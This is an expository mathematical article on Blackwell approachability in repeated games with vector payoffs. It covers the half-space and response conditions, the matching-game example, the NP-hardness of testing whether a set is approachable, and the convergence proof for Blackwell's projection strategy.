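# Blackwell approachability: steering average vector payoffs into a target set

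## Repeated games with vector payoffs

Approachability theory studies repeated games in which each round produces a list of numbers instead of a single score. It began with David Blackwell's 1956 paper *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, in which he asked what a player can guarantee in such a game when the opponent may be hostile. In Blackwell's setup, the player chooses a region of acceptable results before play starts, then tries to steer the running average of the results into that region. He worked out when the player can succeed whatever the opponent does.

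Vector payoffs arise when a round has several consequences with no agreed rate of exchange between them. A delivery firm might count late parcels and liters of fuel without knowing how many liters a late parcel is worth. If the payoff were one number, the firm could ask how much it can be sure of earning. For vectors that question has no clear meaning, since neither (3, 1) nor (1, 3) is larger. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) explains that the sensible replacement is to ask whether the player can guarantee a payoff inside some chosen set.

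The theory analyzes the game only from the player's point of view. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, calls the opponent "Nature" and assumes nothing about its payoffs, aims or rationality. Nature could be one malicious adversary or many people acting independently. Any guarantee must therefore hold against every sequence of Nature's moves.

### Origin

The *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* received Blackwell's eight-page manuscript on 14 September 1954 and published it on 1 March 1956. He had just come to Berkeley from Howard University. In the same decade he spent several summers at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that then worked largely on questions of warfare. He recalled in *An Oral History with David Blackwell* (2003) that he studied there when a duellist with one bullet should fire at an approaching opponent.

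James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, was meanwhile looking for a way to make repeated decisions that would do about as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Approachability also solves this problem, but Hannan did not see that at the time, as he told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) in *A Conversation with James Hannan*. When he finished the work, he told Blackwell, who suggested the Princeton series in which it appeared in 1957. According to Hannan, Blackwell recognized the connection later and put it into a short paper, "Controlled random walks". The bibliography at Celebratio Mathematica places that paper in the proceedings of a congress held in Amsterdam from 2 to 9 September 1954, days before the journal received the longer manuscript. The proceedings were not published until 1956, so the dates alone do not show when Blackwell first saw the link.

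### Rounds, mixed actions and averages

In each round, the player and the opponent simultaneously choose actions $a$ and $b$, each from their own finite list. The pair $(a, b)$ determines the vector payoff $g(a, b)$, a list of $d$ numbers. Each cell of the game table therefore holds a point in $d$-dimensional space instead of the usual single number. Katz set the problem out this way in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, an early follow-up to Blackwell.

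Either side may randomize. A mixed action is a probability distribution over a side's actions, like a loaded die that the side rolls afresh in each round. The reason for rolling dice is an old one in game theory: a side that always takes the same action is usually at a disadvantage, as Dantzig (1956), in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*, notes in the same issue of the journal as Blackwell's paper. If the player uses the mixed action $x$ and the opponent uses $y$, the expected payoff is

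$$g(x, y) = \sum_{a, b} x(a)\, y(b)\, g(a, b).$$

The two players' mixed actions determine the probability of each possible payoff vector. The expected payoff is the average of these vectors, weighted by their probabilities.

Write $g_n$ for the vector payoff that actually occurs in round $n$. The average payoff after $n$ rounds is $\bar g_n = (g_1 + \dots + g_n)/n$, and one more round changes it by a simple rule:

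$$\bar g_{n+1} = \bar g_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\,(g_{n+1} - \bar g_n).$$

So the average moves straight toward the newest payoff, covering $1/(n+1)$ of the distance. In round 2 it moves half the distance, but by round 1,000 a single result, however bad, barely shifts it.

A strategy is a rule that maps the history of play to a mixed action for the next round. The standard theory assumes that the player sees all of the opponent's past actions, which Perchet calls a crucial hypothesis.

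### The geometry of a target

The target set is the closed set of payoff vectors that the player wants the average to reach. ("Closed" means that the set includes its own edge. Nothing is lost by this, since getting arbitrarily near a set and getting arbitrarily near its edge-included version come to the same thing.)

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. The smallest convex set containing all the possible payoffs is their convex hull, which has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins placed at those payoffs. The average payoff can never leave the hull, so cutting away any part of the target set outside it does not change whether the player can succeed, as Perchet shows.

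Half-spaces are the simplest convex sets to work with. Given a list of weights $w$ and a number $c$, the half-space is the set of all vectors $z$ whose weighted sum $w \cdot z$ is at most $c$. In the plane, it is a straight line and everything on one side of it. Keeping the payoff in a half-space means keeping the single number $w \cdot g(x, y)$ at or below $c$, and the classical theory of games is enough for that.

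The distance from a point to a set is the length of the shortest straight line between them, and the point's projection onto the set is where that line meets the set. A convex set has exactly one nearest point, but other sets may have several. For example, every point on a circle is equally close to the circle's center.

### The minimax theorem for a single number

Suppose for now that the payoff is one number, which the player wants to be large. The opponent hides a coin in one hand and the player guesses which, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If neither randomizes, the payoff depends on who moves first. The player earns 0 if they have to announce the guess before the opponent hides the coin, and 1 if they see which hand the coin goes into before guessing.

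With mixed actions the advantage disappears. If the player announces "left or right with probability one half each", the expected payoff is 1/2 wherever the coin is. If the opponent announces the same mixture for hiding it, the expected payoff is again 1/2 whatever the guess. John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every game with finitely many actions and a single number as payoff:

$$\max_x \min_y g(x, y) = \min_y \max_x g(x, y) = v.$$

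On the left, the player commits to a mixed action first and the opponent replies. On the right, the opponent commits first. Moving last never hurts, so the right side is at least as large as the left. The theorem is that the two sides are equal. *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* reports that Émile Borel suspected equality might fail in some games even with mixed actions, before von Neumann proved the theorem in 1928. The common number $v$ is the value of the game.

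For what follows it helps to put the theorem in terms of a target. Let the target set be all numbers from $c$ upward, and compare two statements:

- There is one $x$ such that, for every $y$, the expected payoff is in the target set.
- For every $y$ there is some $x$ such that the expected payoff is in the target set.

The two statements differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, reads that order as the order of moves. If the first statement holds, the player can win even when moving first, while the second guarantees a win only when the player moves last. The minimax theorem makes the statements equivalent for targets of this kind, and both are true exactly when $c$ is at most $v$.

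Repeating such a game does not let the player reach any new targets. If $c$ is at most $v$, the player can use the same safe mixed action in every round. If $c$ is larger, the opponent can repeat a safe mixed action of their own and hold the long-run average down to $v$. The tutorial *Approachability in Two-Player Games* uses a similar argument to prove that the player can reach exactly the same targets in the long run as in a single round, which makes the vector case more surprising.

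### The matching game

Abernethy and colleagues give a very small example in which the equivalence breaks down. The player picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the opponent picks a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the pair $(x, y)$. The possible payoffs fill a square. The target set is the diagonal of that square, where the two numbers agree. (The example also fits the setup with finitely many actions: let each side choose between 0 and 1, and read $x$ and $y$ as the probabilities of choosing 1.)

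A player who moves last can always land on the diagonal by replying $x = y$. But no single $x$ works for all $y$, because a fixed $x$ matches only one of them.

The point $(x, y)$ lies at distance $|x - y|/\sqrt{2}$ from the diagonal. If the player commits to $x$ first, the opponent's best reply is the end of the interval farther from $x$. The player's safest choice is therefore $x = 1/2$, which gives a distance of $1/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.35. If the opponent commits first, the player can set $x = y$, and the distance is 0. Randomizing over $x$ does not remove this dependence on the order of moves, because the expected payoff depends on $x$ only through its average.

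The minimax theorem does not help with the distance itself, even though the distance is a single number that the player wants to make small. Maurice Sion's 1958 generalization of the theorem covers many such functions, but it requires the function to be concave (dome-shaped) in the move of the side that wants it large. As a function of $y$, the distance is V-shaped, with its low point at $y = x$. The opponent can therefore increase the distance by moving $y$ in either direction, and a player who shifts $x$ to limit the distance on one side lets it grow on the other.

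The diagonal is the intersection of two half-spaces, $x - y \le 0$ and $y - x \le 0$. Choosing $x = 0$ keeps the payoff in the first half-space against every $y$, and choosing $x = 1$ keeps it in the second. Each half-space on its own therefore gives a game with a scalar payoff in which the player can meet the requirement while moving first, but no single $x$ meets both requirements against every $y$. Telgarsky describes the general situation as a game with a third participant, who picks the direction in which to measure how far the payoff misses the target and in effect cooperates with the opponent.

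### What repetition adds

Now let the two sides play the matching game over and over, with only the average payoff counting. The player can use a rule that takes no calculation at all: start anywhere, and from then on copy the opponent's previous number, so that $x_t = y_{t-1}$. (Perchet mentions the same trick in connection with forecasting, where predicting yesterday's outcome is enough to make average predictions agree with average outcomes.) After $n$ rounds the player's numbers add up to $x_1 + y_1 + \dots + y_{n-1}$ and the opponent's add up to $y_1 + \dots + y_n$. Nearly everything cancels, and the difference between the totals is $x_1 - y_n$. The distance from the average payoff to the diagonal is therefore

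$$\frac{|x_1 - y_n|}{n\sqrt{2}} \le \frac{1}{n\sqrt{2}},$$

which is below 0.0071 after 100 rounds.

An opponent who knows the rule cannot prevent this. Suppose the player starts with 0 and the opponent alternates 1, 0, 1, 0. The payoff in every round is then $(0, 1)$ or $(1, 0)$, the two corners of the square farthest from the diagonal, yet after any even number of rounds the average payoff is exactly $(1/2, 1/2)$. Approachability guarantees something only about the average payoff, so it may be of little use to someone for whom each round matters.

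Unlike the one-round game, the repeated game averages the payoffs and lets the player respond to the opponent's past moves. The player needs both. Averaging lets misses in opposite directions cancel, but it is not enough if the player fixes all the numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in advance. Suppose one opponent always plays 0 and another always plays 1. After each round, the average of the player's numbers is at least 1/2 away from 0 or at least 1/2 away from 1, so against at least one of these opponents the average payoff is far from the diagonal infinitely often. Memory without averaging is not enough either, because the player must still choose each number without knowing the opponent's current one. With both, the player can reach sets that are, as Telgarsky puts it, "much richer" than those the player can force in one round.

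### Approachable and excludable sets

The formal definition, in Perchet's version, is as follows. A closed set $S$ is approachable if the player has a strategy $\sigma$ such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a round $N$ such that, for every strategy $\tau$ of the opponent,

$$P_{\sigma, \tau}\Big(\sup_{n \ge N} \mathrm{dist}(\bar g_n, S) \ge \varepsilon\Big) \le \varepsilon.$$

With probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the average payoff stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target set from round $N$ on. The condition is probabilistic because both players may randomize. If neither does, the average must stay within $\varepsilon$ of the set from round $N$ on.

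Because the clause about the strategy comes first, a single strategy must work for every tolerance and against every opponent. The opponents come after it, so they include one who knows the strategy completely and can work out the player's next mixed action, but not the action that will be drawn from it. The player is therefore in effect moving first in every round, which is the harder position, and this makes the success of the copying rule notable.

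The definition is uniform because it also fixes the round $N$ before the opponent's strategy. The player can state in advance how long the average will take to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target set, whatever the opponent does. Abernethy and colleagues use a looser definition, in which the average must converge against each sequence of opposing moves, but the time it takes may depend on the sequence.

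The following strategy for the matching game meets the looser definition but fails the strict one. The player copies as before, except that if the opponent plays exactly 1 for the first time in round $k$, the player plays 0 for the next $k^2$ rounds and then goes back to copying for good. Against any particular opponent, the player eventually resumes copying and the average payoff returns to the diagonal. But an opponent can play 0 until a late round $k$, then switch to 1 and stay there. If $k$ is large, the average is close to the corner $(0, 1)$ after those $k^2$ rounds. Since the opponent can make $k$ as large as it likes, no $N$ works against every opponent, and the player can't know in advance how many rounds to plan for.

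Excludability is the opponent's counterpart to approachability. A set $S$ is excludable if, for some $\delta > 0$, the opponent can approach the set of all points at distance $\delta$ or more from $S$. The opponent needs a single strategy that works against every strategy of the player, with the same uniformity as in approachability. The average payoff then stays at least a fixed positive distance from $S$ from some round on, except with arbitrarily small probability.

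The matching game has both excludable and approachable sets. The point $(1/2, 1/2)$ is excludable because an opponent who always plays 1 holds the second coordinate of the average at 1, so the average stays at least 1/2 away from the point. The vertical line through that point is approachable by a player who always plays 1/2. The diagonal is also approachable. Every closed set that contains an approachable set is approachable by the same strategy.

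A set cannot be both approachable and excludable, but it can be neither. If $S$ is not approachable, then for each strategy of the player there is a fixed distance such that, however late in the game it is, some opponent can still bring the average payoff that far from $S$ at a later round. The opponent may need a different strategy against each strategy of the player, and may be unable to keep the average away from $S$. Excludability requires a single opponent strategy that keeps the average away from $S$ against every strategy of the player. Blackwell found sets that are neither approachable nor excludable, as Telgarsky notes, but no convex set is of this kind. A convex set is approachable if it passes either of two equivalent tests, one on the half-spaces that contain it and one on the player's replies to the opponent's mixed actions, and excludable otherwise.

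## When a convex set can be approached

Both tests turn a question about an endless game into a question about a single round. Let $S$ be a closed convex target set with at least one point in it. The following three statements are then equivalent:

- $S$ is approachable.
- For every half-space that contains $S$, the player has one mixed action $x$ that keeps the expected payoff $g(x, y)$ in that half-space whatever $y$ the opponent uses. This is the half-space condition.
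- For every mixed action $y$ of the opponent, the player has a reply $x$ that puts $g(x, y)$ in $S$. This is the response condition.

*Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) puts all three into one theorem. According to Abernethy and colleagues, however, the half-space condition comes from Blackwell's main theorem and the response condition from one of its corollaries. They prefer the corollary because it looks more like the minimax theorem. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2013), in *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring*, call the half-space condition "primal" and the response condition "dual". In their view, the dual is formally simpler to check, while the primal leads directly to a strategy.

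Each condition gives the player an advantage that the repeated game does not. Under the half-space condition, the player moves first but only has to keep the expected payoff in one half-space containing $S$ at a time, and may use a different mixed action for each. Under the response condition, the player must get the expected payoff into $S$ itself, but knows the opponent's mixed action before choosing. In the repeated game, the player must bring the average payoff to $S$ while in effect moving first. Meeting either of the easier conditions does not guarantee reaching $S$ in a single round, and it is not obvious that it should be enough in the repeated game.

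If the opponent fixes $y$ and the player varies $x$, the expected payoff ranges over a set $T(y)$, the convex hull of the points $g(a, y)$ for the player's actions $a$. Katz states the response condition as the requirement that the target set $S$ intersect every $T(y)$. If instead the player fixes $x$ and the opponent varies $y$, the expected payoff ranges over a set $R(x)$, the convex hull of the points $g(x, b)$ for the opponent's actions $b$. The half-space condition is that every half-space containing $S$ also contains all of $R(x)$ for at least one $x$. In the matching game, $T(y)$ is the horizontal line across the square at height $y$, and $R(x)$ is the vertical line at $x$.

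Katz also found that a player who learns nothing about the opponent's moves can approach a closed set only if it contains an entire $R(x)$, in which case repeating one mixed action forever is enough. The diagonal of the square contains no vertical line, so a player without information cannot approach it. But Mannor and colleagues prove that a player who can approach a half-space with full information can also approach it with no information. Information about the opponent therefore matters only for targets that are not half-spaces, where the player may have to switch from one safe mixed action to another.

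### Why the two conditions agree

To stay in a half-space with weights $w$ and bound $c$, the player has to hold the single number $w \cdot g(x, y)$ at or below $c$. For given weights, the tightest half-space containing $S$ has the bound

$$h(w) = \sup_{z \in S} w \cdot z,$$

the largest weighted sum in $S$ (or the least upper bound, if $S$ has no largest). A looser bound only makes the player's task easier, so the half-space condition comes down to

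$$\min_x \max_y\, w \cdot g(x, y) \le h(w) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

If $S$ stretches without limit in the direction $w$, then $h(w)$ is infinite and there is nothing to check.

Now suppose the response condition holds, and take any half-space containing $S$. Against each $y$ the player has a reply $x_y$ that puts the payoff in $S$, and therefore in the half-space, so $w \cdot g(x_y, y) \le c$. This gives

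$$\max_y \min_x\, w \cdot g(x, y) \le c.$$

Here the opponent commits first. But the payoff is now one number, so the minimax theorem applies and the player does just as well by committing first:

$$\min_x \max_y\, w \cdot g(x, y) \le c.$$

The $x$ that attains this minimum is safe for the half-space. The argument does not construct it from the replies $x_y$, which may be quite different from it. To find it, the player has to solve the scalar game.

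For the converse, suppose the response condition fails. Then some mixed action $y_0$ of the opponent leaves a menu $T(y_0)$ that does not intersect $S$. Both sets are convex, so a flat boundary separates them. To construct one, take the closest pair of points, $s$ in $S$ and $t$ in $T(y_0)$, and let $w = t - s$. Every point $z$ of $S$ satisfies $w \cdot z \le w \cdot s$. If some $z$ did not, the segment from $s$ to $z$ would still lie in $S$, and points on it near $s$ would be closer to $t$ than $s$ is. By the same reasoning, every point $z$ of $T(y_0)$ satisfies $w \cdot z \ge w \cdot t$, and $w \cdot t$ exceeds $w \cdot s$ by the squared length of $w$.

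The half-space $w \cdot z \le w \cdot s$ therefore contains $S$ and no point of $T(y_0)$. Whatever $x$ the player commits to, the opponent can answer with $y_0$ and put the payoff outside the half-space, so the half-space condition fails too. This half of the proof, which follows Abernethy and colleagues, uses geometry but not the minimax theorem, which is needed only where the order of moves has to change.

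### When the opponent has a winning mixed action

If $T(y_0)$ does not intersect $S$, the opponent can prevent the player from approaching $S$ by playing $y_0$ in every round. However the player reacts to past rounds, the expected payoff in each round lies in $T(y_0)$. Since $T(y_0)$ is convex, the average of these expected payoffs also lies in $T(y_0)$.

The actual average differs from this only by random error, which has mean zero in each round, whatever happened before. If no payoff vector is longer than $M$, the average error after $n$ rounds has a root-mean-square length of at most $M/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percent of $M$ after 10,000 rounds. This bound holds for every strategy of the player. The menu $T(y_0)$ lies at a positive distance from $S$, so from some round on the average payoff stays away from $S$, except with arbitrarily small probability. Therefore $S$ is excludable, and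 so not approachable.

Blackwell used the half-space condition to construct a strategy for the repeated game. In each round, the player projects the average payoff onto $S$ and chooses a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff in the half-space that contains $S$ and whose boundary passes through the projection, perpendicular to the gap. Blackwell proved that the average payoff then converges to $S$. The response condition, the half-space condition and approachability are therefore equivalent. The response condition implies the half-space condition, which implies approachability, and approachability implies the response condition because without it the opponent could keep the average payoff away from $S$.

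It also follows, as Perchet states alongside the theorem, that every closed convex set $S$ is either approachable or excludable. In a single round, it can happen that neither side can guarantee its goal. In the matching game, for example, no $x$ guarantees a payoff on the diagonal, and no $y$ guarantees a payoff off it. When the game is repeated, the player can approach the diagonal. More generally, the player can approach $S$ in the long run if the opponent cannot keep the payoff out of $S$ when committing first in a single round.

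The result is, in the words of Blackwell's title, an "analog of the minimax theorem" because the equivalence of the two conditions is von Neumann's theorem when the payoff is a single number and the target is all numbers from $c$ upward.

An opponent who can exclude a set can also prove it briefly. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Approachability in repeated games*, consider flat-sided convex targets and show that such a target is excludable exactly when there are weights $w$ and a mixed action $y_0$ with

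$$\max_{z \in S} w \cdot z < w \cdot g(a, y_0) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ of the player}.$$

Anyone with the pair $(w, y_0)$ can confirm the claim by checking one inequality per action. If the inequality holds for every action, it also holds for every mixed action, because randomizing only averages the right-hand sides.

### The matching game under both tests

The diagonal meets the response condition because the player can answer any $y$ with $x = y$. The half-space condition is harder to verify because it must hold for every choice of weights $(u_1, u_2)$.

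Points on the diagonal have the form $(z, z)$ with $z$ between 0 and 1. Their weighted sum is $z(u_1 + u_2)$, so the bound is

$$h(u_1, u_2) = \max(0,\, u_1 + u_2).$$

If the player commits to $x$, the opponent can push the weighted sum up to $u_1 x + \max(0, u_2)$. The player controls only the first term and should make it as small as possible:

- If $u_1$ is positive, the player picks $x = 0$. The worst case is $\max(0, u_2)$, which is no more than $\max(0, u_1 + u_2)$.
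- If $u_1$ is negative, the player picks $x = 1$. The worst case is $\max(u_1, u_1 + u_2)$, which is also within the bound.
- If $u_1$ is zero, the player's choice has no effect, and the worst case equals the bound.

So the diagonal satisfies the condition. For example, with weights $(-1, 2)$ the bound is 1. Playing $x = 1$ gives $-1 + 2y$, which never exceeds 1, whereas $x = 1/2$ would let the opponent reach $3/2$. The safe choice of $x$ jumps from one end of the interval to the other when $u_1$ changes sign, so a player who wants to stay near the diagonal must be ready to switch between the two ends.

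The midpoint of the diagonal, $(1/2, 1/2)$, is excludable, so it must fail both tests. When $y = 0$, every payoff has the form $(x, 0)$, so no reply reaches the midpoint. The half-space test fails at the weights $(0, -1)$ because the corresponding half-space consists of the payoffs whose second coordinate is at least $1/2$, and the player has no influence over that coordinate.

By the response condition, a closed convex set inside the square is approachable in this game exactly when it touches both the bottom and top edges. It must touch both because the opponent can hold the height of the average payoff at 0 or at 1. If it does, convexity gives it a point at every height in between, so the player has a reply to every $y$. The diagonal, the opposite diagonal (where the player replies with $x = 1 - y$) and the vertical line through the center all qualify. They have only the midpoint in common,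 and the midpoint is excludable. So a player may be able to meet each of several requirements in the long run but not all of them together.

The half-space condition covers every half-space that contains the set, including those that follow only from combining the inequalities that define it. For example, four inequalities define the midpoint: $z_1 \le z_2$, $z_2 \le z_1$, $z_1 \le 1/2$ and $z_1 \ge 1/2$. The player can enforce any one of them in a single round, using $x = 0$ for the first and third and $x = 1$ for the second and fourth. But the first and fourth together imply $z_2 \ge 1/2$, which the player cannot control. That half-space also contains the midpoint, so the condition covers it too.

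### What the proofs need from the game

The expected payoff is bilinear, meaning linear in $x$ for fixed $y$ and in $y$ for fixed $x$. The sets of mixed actions are compact, which here means closed and bounded. Both properties hold automatically when each side has finitely many actions and may randomize, so their importance is easy to miss.

Bilinearity lets the minimax theorem apply to each scalar game. It also makes the menu $T(y_0)$ convex. Without convexity, there might be no flat boundary between the menu and $S$, and the player could average payoffs from the menu to reach a point outside the menu. Compactness guarantees that the player has a best mixed action and that a menu disjoint from $S$ is a positive distance away from it. Unbounded convex sets can come arbitrarily close without meeting, as the horizontal axis and the region above the curve $1/t$ for $t > 0$ do.

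Without randomization, the dichotomy fails even for scalar payoffs. In the coin-guessing game, suppose the target is an average score of at least 1/2 and neither side may randomize. The response condition holds because the side that moves last wins every round. For the same reason, an opponent who knows the player's rule can hold the score at 0, and a player who knows the opponent's rule can hold it at 1, so the target is neither approachable nor excludable. Telgarsky shows that, in any scalar game where the order of moves affects the value, a target between the two values is neither approachable nor excludable.

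Telgarsky also separates the part of the theory that needs the minimax theorem from the part that does not. When minimax theorems fail, a geometric test with half-spaces, in which the player always moves first, still identifies the approachable sets. The response condition, that the player has a reply to everything, relies on more special structure, and without a minimax theorem it no longer guarantees that the player has a safe first move.

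But that structure need not come from bilinearity. Perchet extends the convex theorem to infinite sets of actions and to payoffs that are not linear in either side's choice. He assumes instead that the payoffs are bounded, that each menu together with its boundary is compact and convex, and that every scalar game arising from a half-space containing the target has a value. The response condition then works as before, with each menu taken to include its boundary. The player's side of the proof uses the assumption about values, and the opponent's side uses the shape of the menus.

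Randomizing helps only if the opponent cannot see the result before choosing. Mannor and Tsitsiklis study a variant in which the opponent sees the player's action first. For the flat-sided targets they consider, the half-space condition must then hold with a single action instead of a mixed one. The diagonal still meets this condition in the matching game with only the actions 0 and 1, because those are the safe choices found above. The coin-guessing target does not, because neither "left" nor "right" guarantees anything against an opponent who hears the guess.

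### Testing a target by computer

For one set of weights the half-space test is a routine calculation. The player looks for probabilities $x(a)$ that make the number $v$ as small as possible, subject to

$$\sum_a x(a)\, w \cdot g(a, b) \le v \quad \text{for every action } b \text{ of the opponent}.$$

This is a linear program, which means minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints. Computers can solve such problems efficiently even with thousands of constraints. If the smallest $v$ is at most $h(w)$, the half-space passes. For a flat-sided target, computing $h(w)$ is also a linear program.

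Testing every direction is difficult because there are infinitely many. An opponent trying to exclude the set has to find the weights and the mixed action together, and the inequalities multiply these two unknowns. The problem is linear if either one is fixed, but not if both are free. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether a set is approachable is NP-hard, even if the target is a single point. An efficient general method would therefore give an efficient way to solve every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes".

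Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The input is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the $n$ variables satisfies all of them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn such a list into a game in which the opponent can exclude the point zero exactly when a satisfying assignment exists.

The weights contain two positive entries for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negation. A literal (a variable or its negation) counts as true if its entry is at least $1/(3n)$ of the sum of all the entries. One group of inequalities requires the average of the two entries in each pair, weighted by the opponent's mixed action, to be below this threshold. At least one of the two entries must then be below it, so a variable and its negation cannot both count as true. Another group requires the three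 entries for each clause to add up to more than three times the threshold, so at least one literal in each clause must count as true.

Any solution therefore gives an assignment that makes every clause true. Conversely, given a satisfying assignment, we can set the entries for true statements to 10 and for false ones to 1. All the entries then add up to $11n$, so the entries in each clause must total more than 11, and a single true statement brings that total to at least 12. The opponent's mixed action puts nine tenths of each pair's probability on the smaller entry, which keeps the averages low enough.

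The problem stays NP-hard when the target is the set of all vectors with no negative coordinate, which is a natural target in practice because it sets a separate minimum for each coordinate. The midpoint example shows the source of the difficulty on a small scale. Each minimum may be easy to secure by itself, but the player must also secure every weighted combination of them, and the number of combinations that matter can grow very quickly with the number of coordinates.

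Although the problem is hard in general, Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that the conditions are fairly easy to verify in some applications, as they are for the diagonal, where one formula covers every reply. They also give an approximate test for bounded targets, with two tolerances, $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$. The algorithm takes a finite grid of directions and solves the linear programs for each one. If the opponent wins in some direction even after the target is enlarged by $\varepsilon_1$ on all sides, that enlarged target is excludable. Otherwise, the target enlarged by $\varepsilon_2$ is approachable.

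The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1)$ when the number of coordinates is fixed, but it is exponential in the number of coordinates. Halving the gap between the tolerances multiplies the bound on the number of directions by about 4 for payoffs with two coordinates, and by about 1,000 for payoffs with ten.

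## Blackwell's strategy and how fast it works

Testing whether a set is approachable can be very slow, but steering toward an approachable set is much easier. In each round, Blackwell's strategy needs a safe mixed action for only one direction, the one in which the average payoff currently misses the target set.

### One round, step by step

Let $S$ be a closed convex set that satisfies the half-space condition. In round 1 the player may do anything. After $n$ rounds, the player prepares the next move as follows:

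1. Compute the average payoff $\bar g_n$.
2. Project it onto the target set, which gives the nearest point $\pi_n$ of $S$.
3. If the average is already in $S$, play any action. Otherwise, take the gap $w_n = \bar g_n - \pi_n$ as a list of weights.
4. Solve the scalar game with payoff $w_n \cdot g(a, b)$, in which the player wants the number to be small and the opponent is assumed to want it large.
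5. Draw an action from the safe mixed action $x_{n+1}$ of that game, observe the vector payoff, and return to step 1.

The half-space of all $z$ with $w_n \cdot z \le w_n \cdot \pi_n$ contains $S$, so the half-space condition guarantees that step 4 yields an $x_{n+1}$ with

$$w_n \cdot g(x_{n+1}, y) \le w_n \cdot \pi_n \quad \text{for every } y.$$

As Perchet points out, each round requires one projection onto a convex set and one linear program. In *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) separate the two tasks by assuming a "halfspace oracle", any procedure that takes a direction and returns a safe action for it. The projection depends only on the target set, and the oracle depends on the payoff table.

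A player can also run the strategy without first testing whether $S$ is approachable. If it is not, the best value in step 4 may at some point exceed $w_n \cdot \pi_n$. In that case, $w_n$ and the opponent's safe mixed action in that scalar game prove that $S$ is excludable.

### Why the average payoff converges

Let $\delta_n$ be the distance from $\bar g_n$ to $S$. The new average may have a new nearest point in $S$, but the old one, $\pi_n$, is still available, so $\delta_{n+1}$ is at most the distance from $\bar g_{n+1}$ to $\pi_n$. The rule for updating an average gives

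$$(n+1)(\bar g_{n+1} - \pi_n) = n(\bar g_n - \pi_n) + (g_{n+1} - \pi_n).$$

Taking the squared length of both sides leads to

$$(n+1)^2 \delta_{n+1}^2 \le n^2 \delta_n^2 + \|g_{n+1} - \pi_n\|^2 + 2n\, w_n \cdot (g_{n+1} - \pi_n).$$

The last term, the cross term, is the only one that the player can control. Given the history, the expected value of $g_{n+1}$ is $g(x_{n+1}, y)$, where $y$ is whatever mixed action the opponent uses. By the choice of $x_{n+1}$, the cross term is then at most zero in expectation. (If the average is already in $S$, then $w_n = 0$ and the term vanishes.)

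For the middle term, let $K$ be the largest distance between a possible payoff and a point of the target set, after cutting away any part of the target outside the convex hull of the payoffs. The middle term is at most $K^2$, so the expected value of $n^2\delta_n^2$ grows by at most $K^2$ per round. After $n$ rounds it is at most $nK^2$, and therefore

$$E[\delta_n^2] \le \frac{K^2}{n}, \qquad E[\delta_n] \le \frac{K}{\sqrt n}.$$

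The second bound follows from the first because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

The worst case for the player is a cross term of zero, when the new payoff lies at a right angle to the gap. This is like a walker who always takes a step of length 1 at a right angle to the line back to the starting point. By Pythagoras, each step adds 1 to the squared distance, so after $n$ steps the walker is $\sqrt n$ from the start. Dividing by $n$ to get an average gives $1/\sqrt n$.

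If no payoff vector is longer than $M$, then $K$ is at most $2M$ and the bound becomes $2M/\sqrt n$. Perchet and Lee et al. both state this bound. If the target is the single point zero, $K$ is at most $M$ and the bound is $M/\sqrt n$. Perchet proves this smaller bound for every approachable convex cone, which is a convex set that contains all nonnegative multiples of its points, such as the set of vectors with no negative coordinate. For a cone, one can compare the new total payoff with $n\pi_n$ instead of $(n+1)\pi_n$ in the proof, because $n\pi_n/(n+1)$ is still in the cone. The middle term then shrinks to $\|g_{n+1}\|^2$.

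The argument still works if the solver is slightly wrong. Suppose the mixed action in step 4 only guarantees that $w_n \cdot (g(x_{n+1}, y) - \pi_n)$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Adding up the errors gives $E[\delta_n^2] \le K^2/n + \varepsilon$, so the average payoff is eventually within about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the target. If the errors shrink to zero over time, the expected distance also goes to zero.

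Some players may care more about recent rounds than early ones. Perchet shows that the strategy still works if the player steers a weighted average of the payoffs instead of the plain one. With weights $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n$, the bound becomes $K \sqrt{\sum \omega_m^2} / \sum \omega_m$. If round $m$ has weight $m$, this is about 15 percent larger than the unweighted bound, $K/\sqrt n$.

### From the expected distance to the actual one

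A small expected distance in each round does not by itself make a set approachable. The definition also requires the average payoff to stay near the target in all later rounds at once, with high probability. Dividing the inequality above by $(n+1)^2$ shows that, given the history, the expected value of $\delta_{n+1}^2$ is at most $\delta_n^2 + K^2/(n+1)^2$. Now add to $\delta_n^2$ all the increases that this inequality still allows:

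$$V_n = \delta_n^2 + K^2 \sum_{k > n} \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

Whatever has happened so far, the expected value of $V_{n+1}$ is no larger than $V_n$. Probability theorists call such a sequence a supermartingale. The sum is less than $1/n$, so the expected value of $V_n$ is at most $2K^2/n$. Joseph Doob's inequality for nonnegative supermartingales limits the chance that the sequence ever climbs to a given height, and here it yields

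$$P\Big(\sup_{m \ge n} \delta_m \ge \eta\Big) \le \frac{2K^2}{\eta^2 n}.$$

For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the player can therefore calculate the round $N = 2K^2/\varepsilon^3$ before play starts. In the matching game $K^2 = 2$, so a tolerance of 0.1 gives $N = 4{,}000$. The formula doesn't depend on the opponent, as the uniform definition of approachability requires. The bound goes to zero for every $\eta$, so the average payoff converges to $S$ with probability one. Perchet credits Blackwell with the bound on the expected distance, and Mertens, Sorin and Zamir with the bound on the probability.

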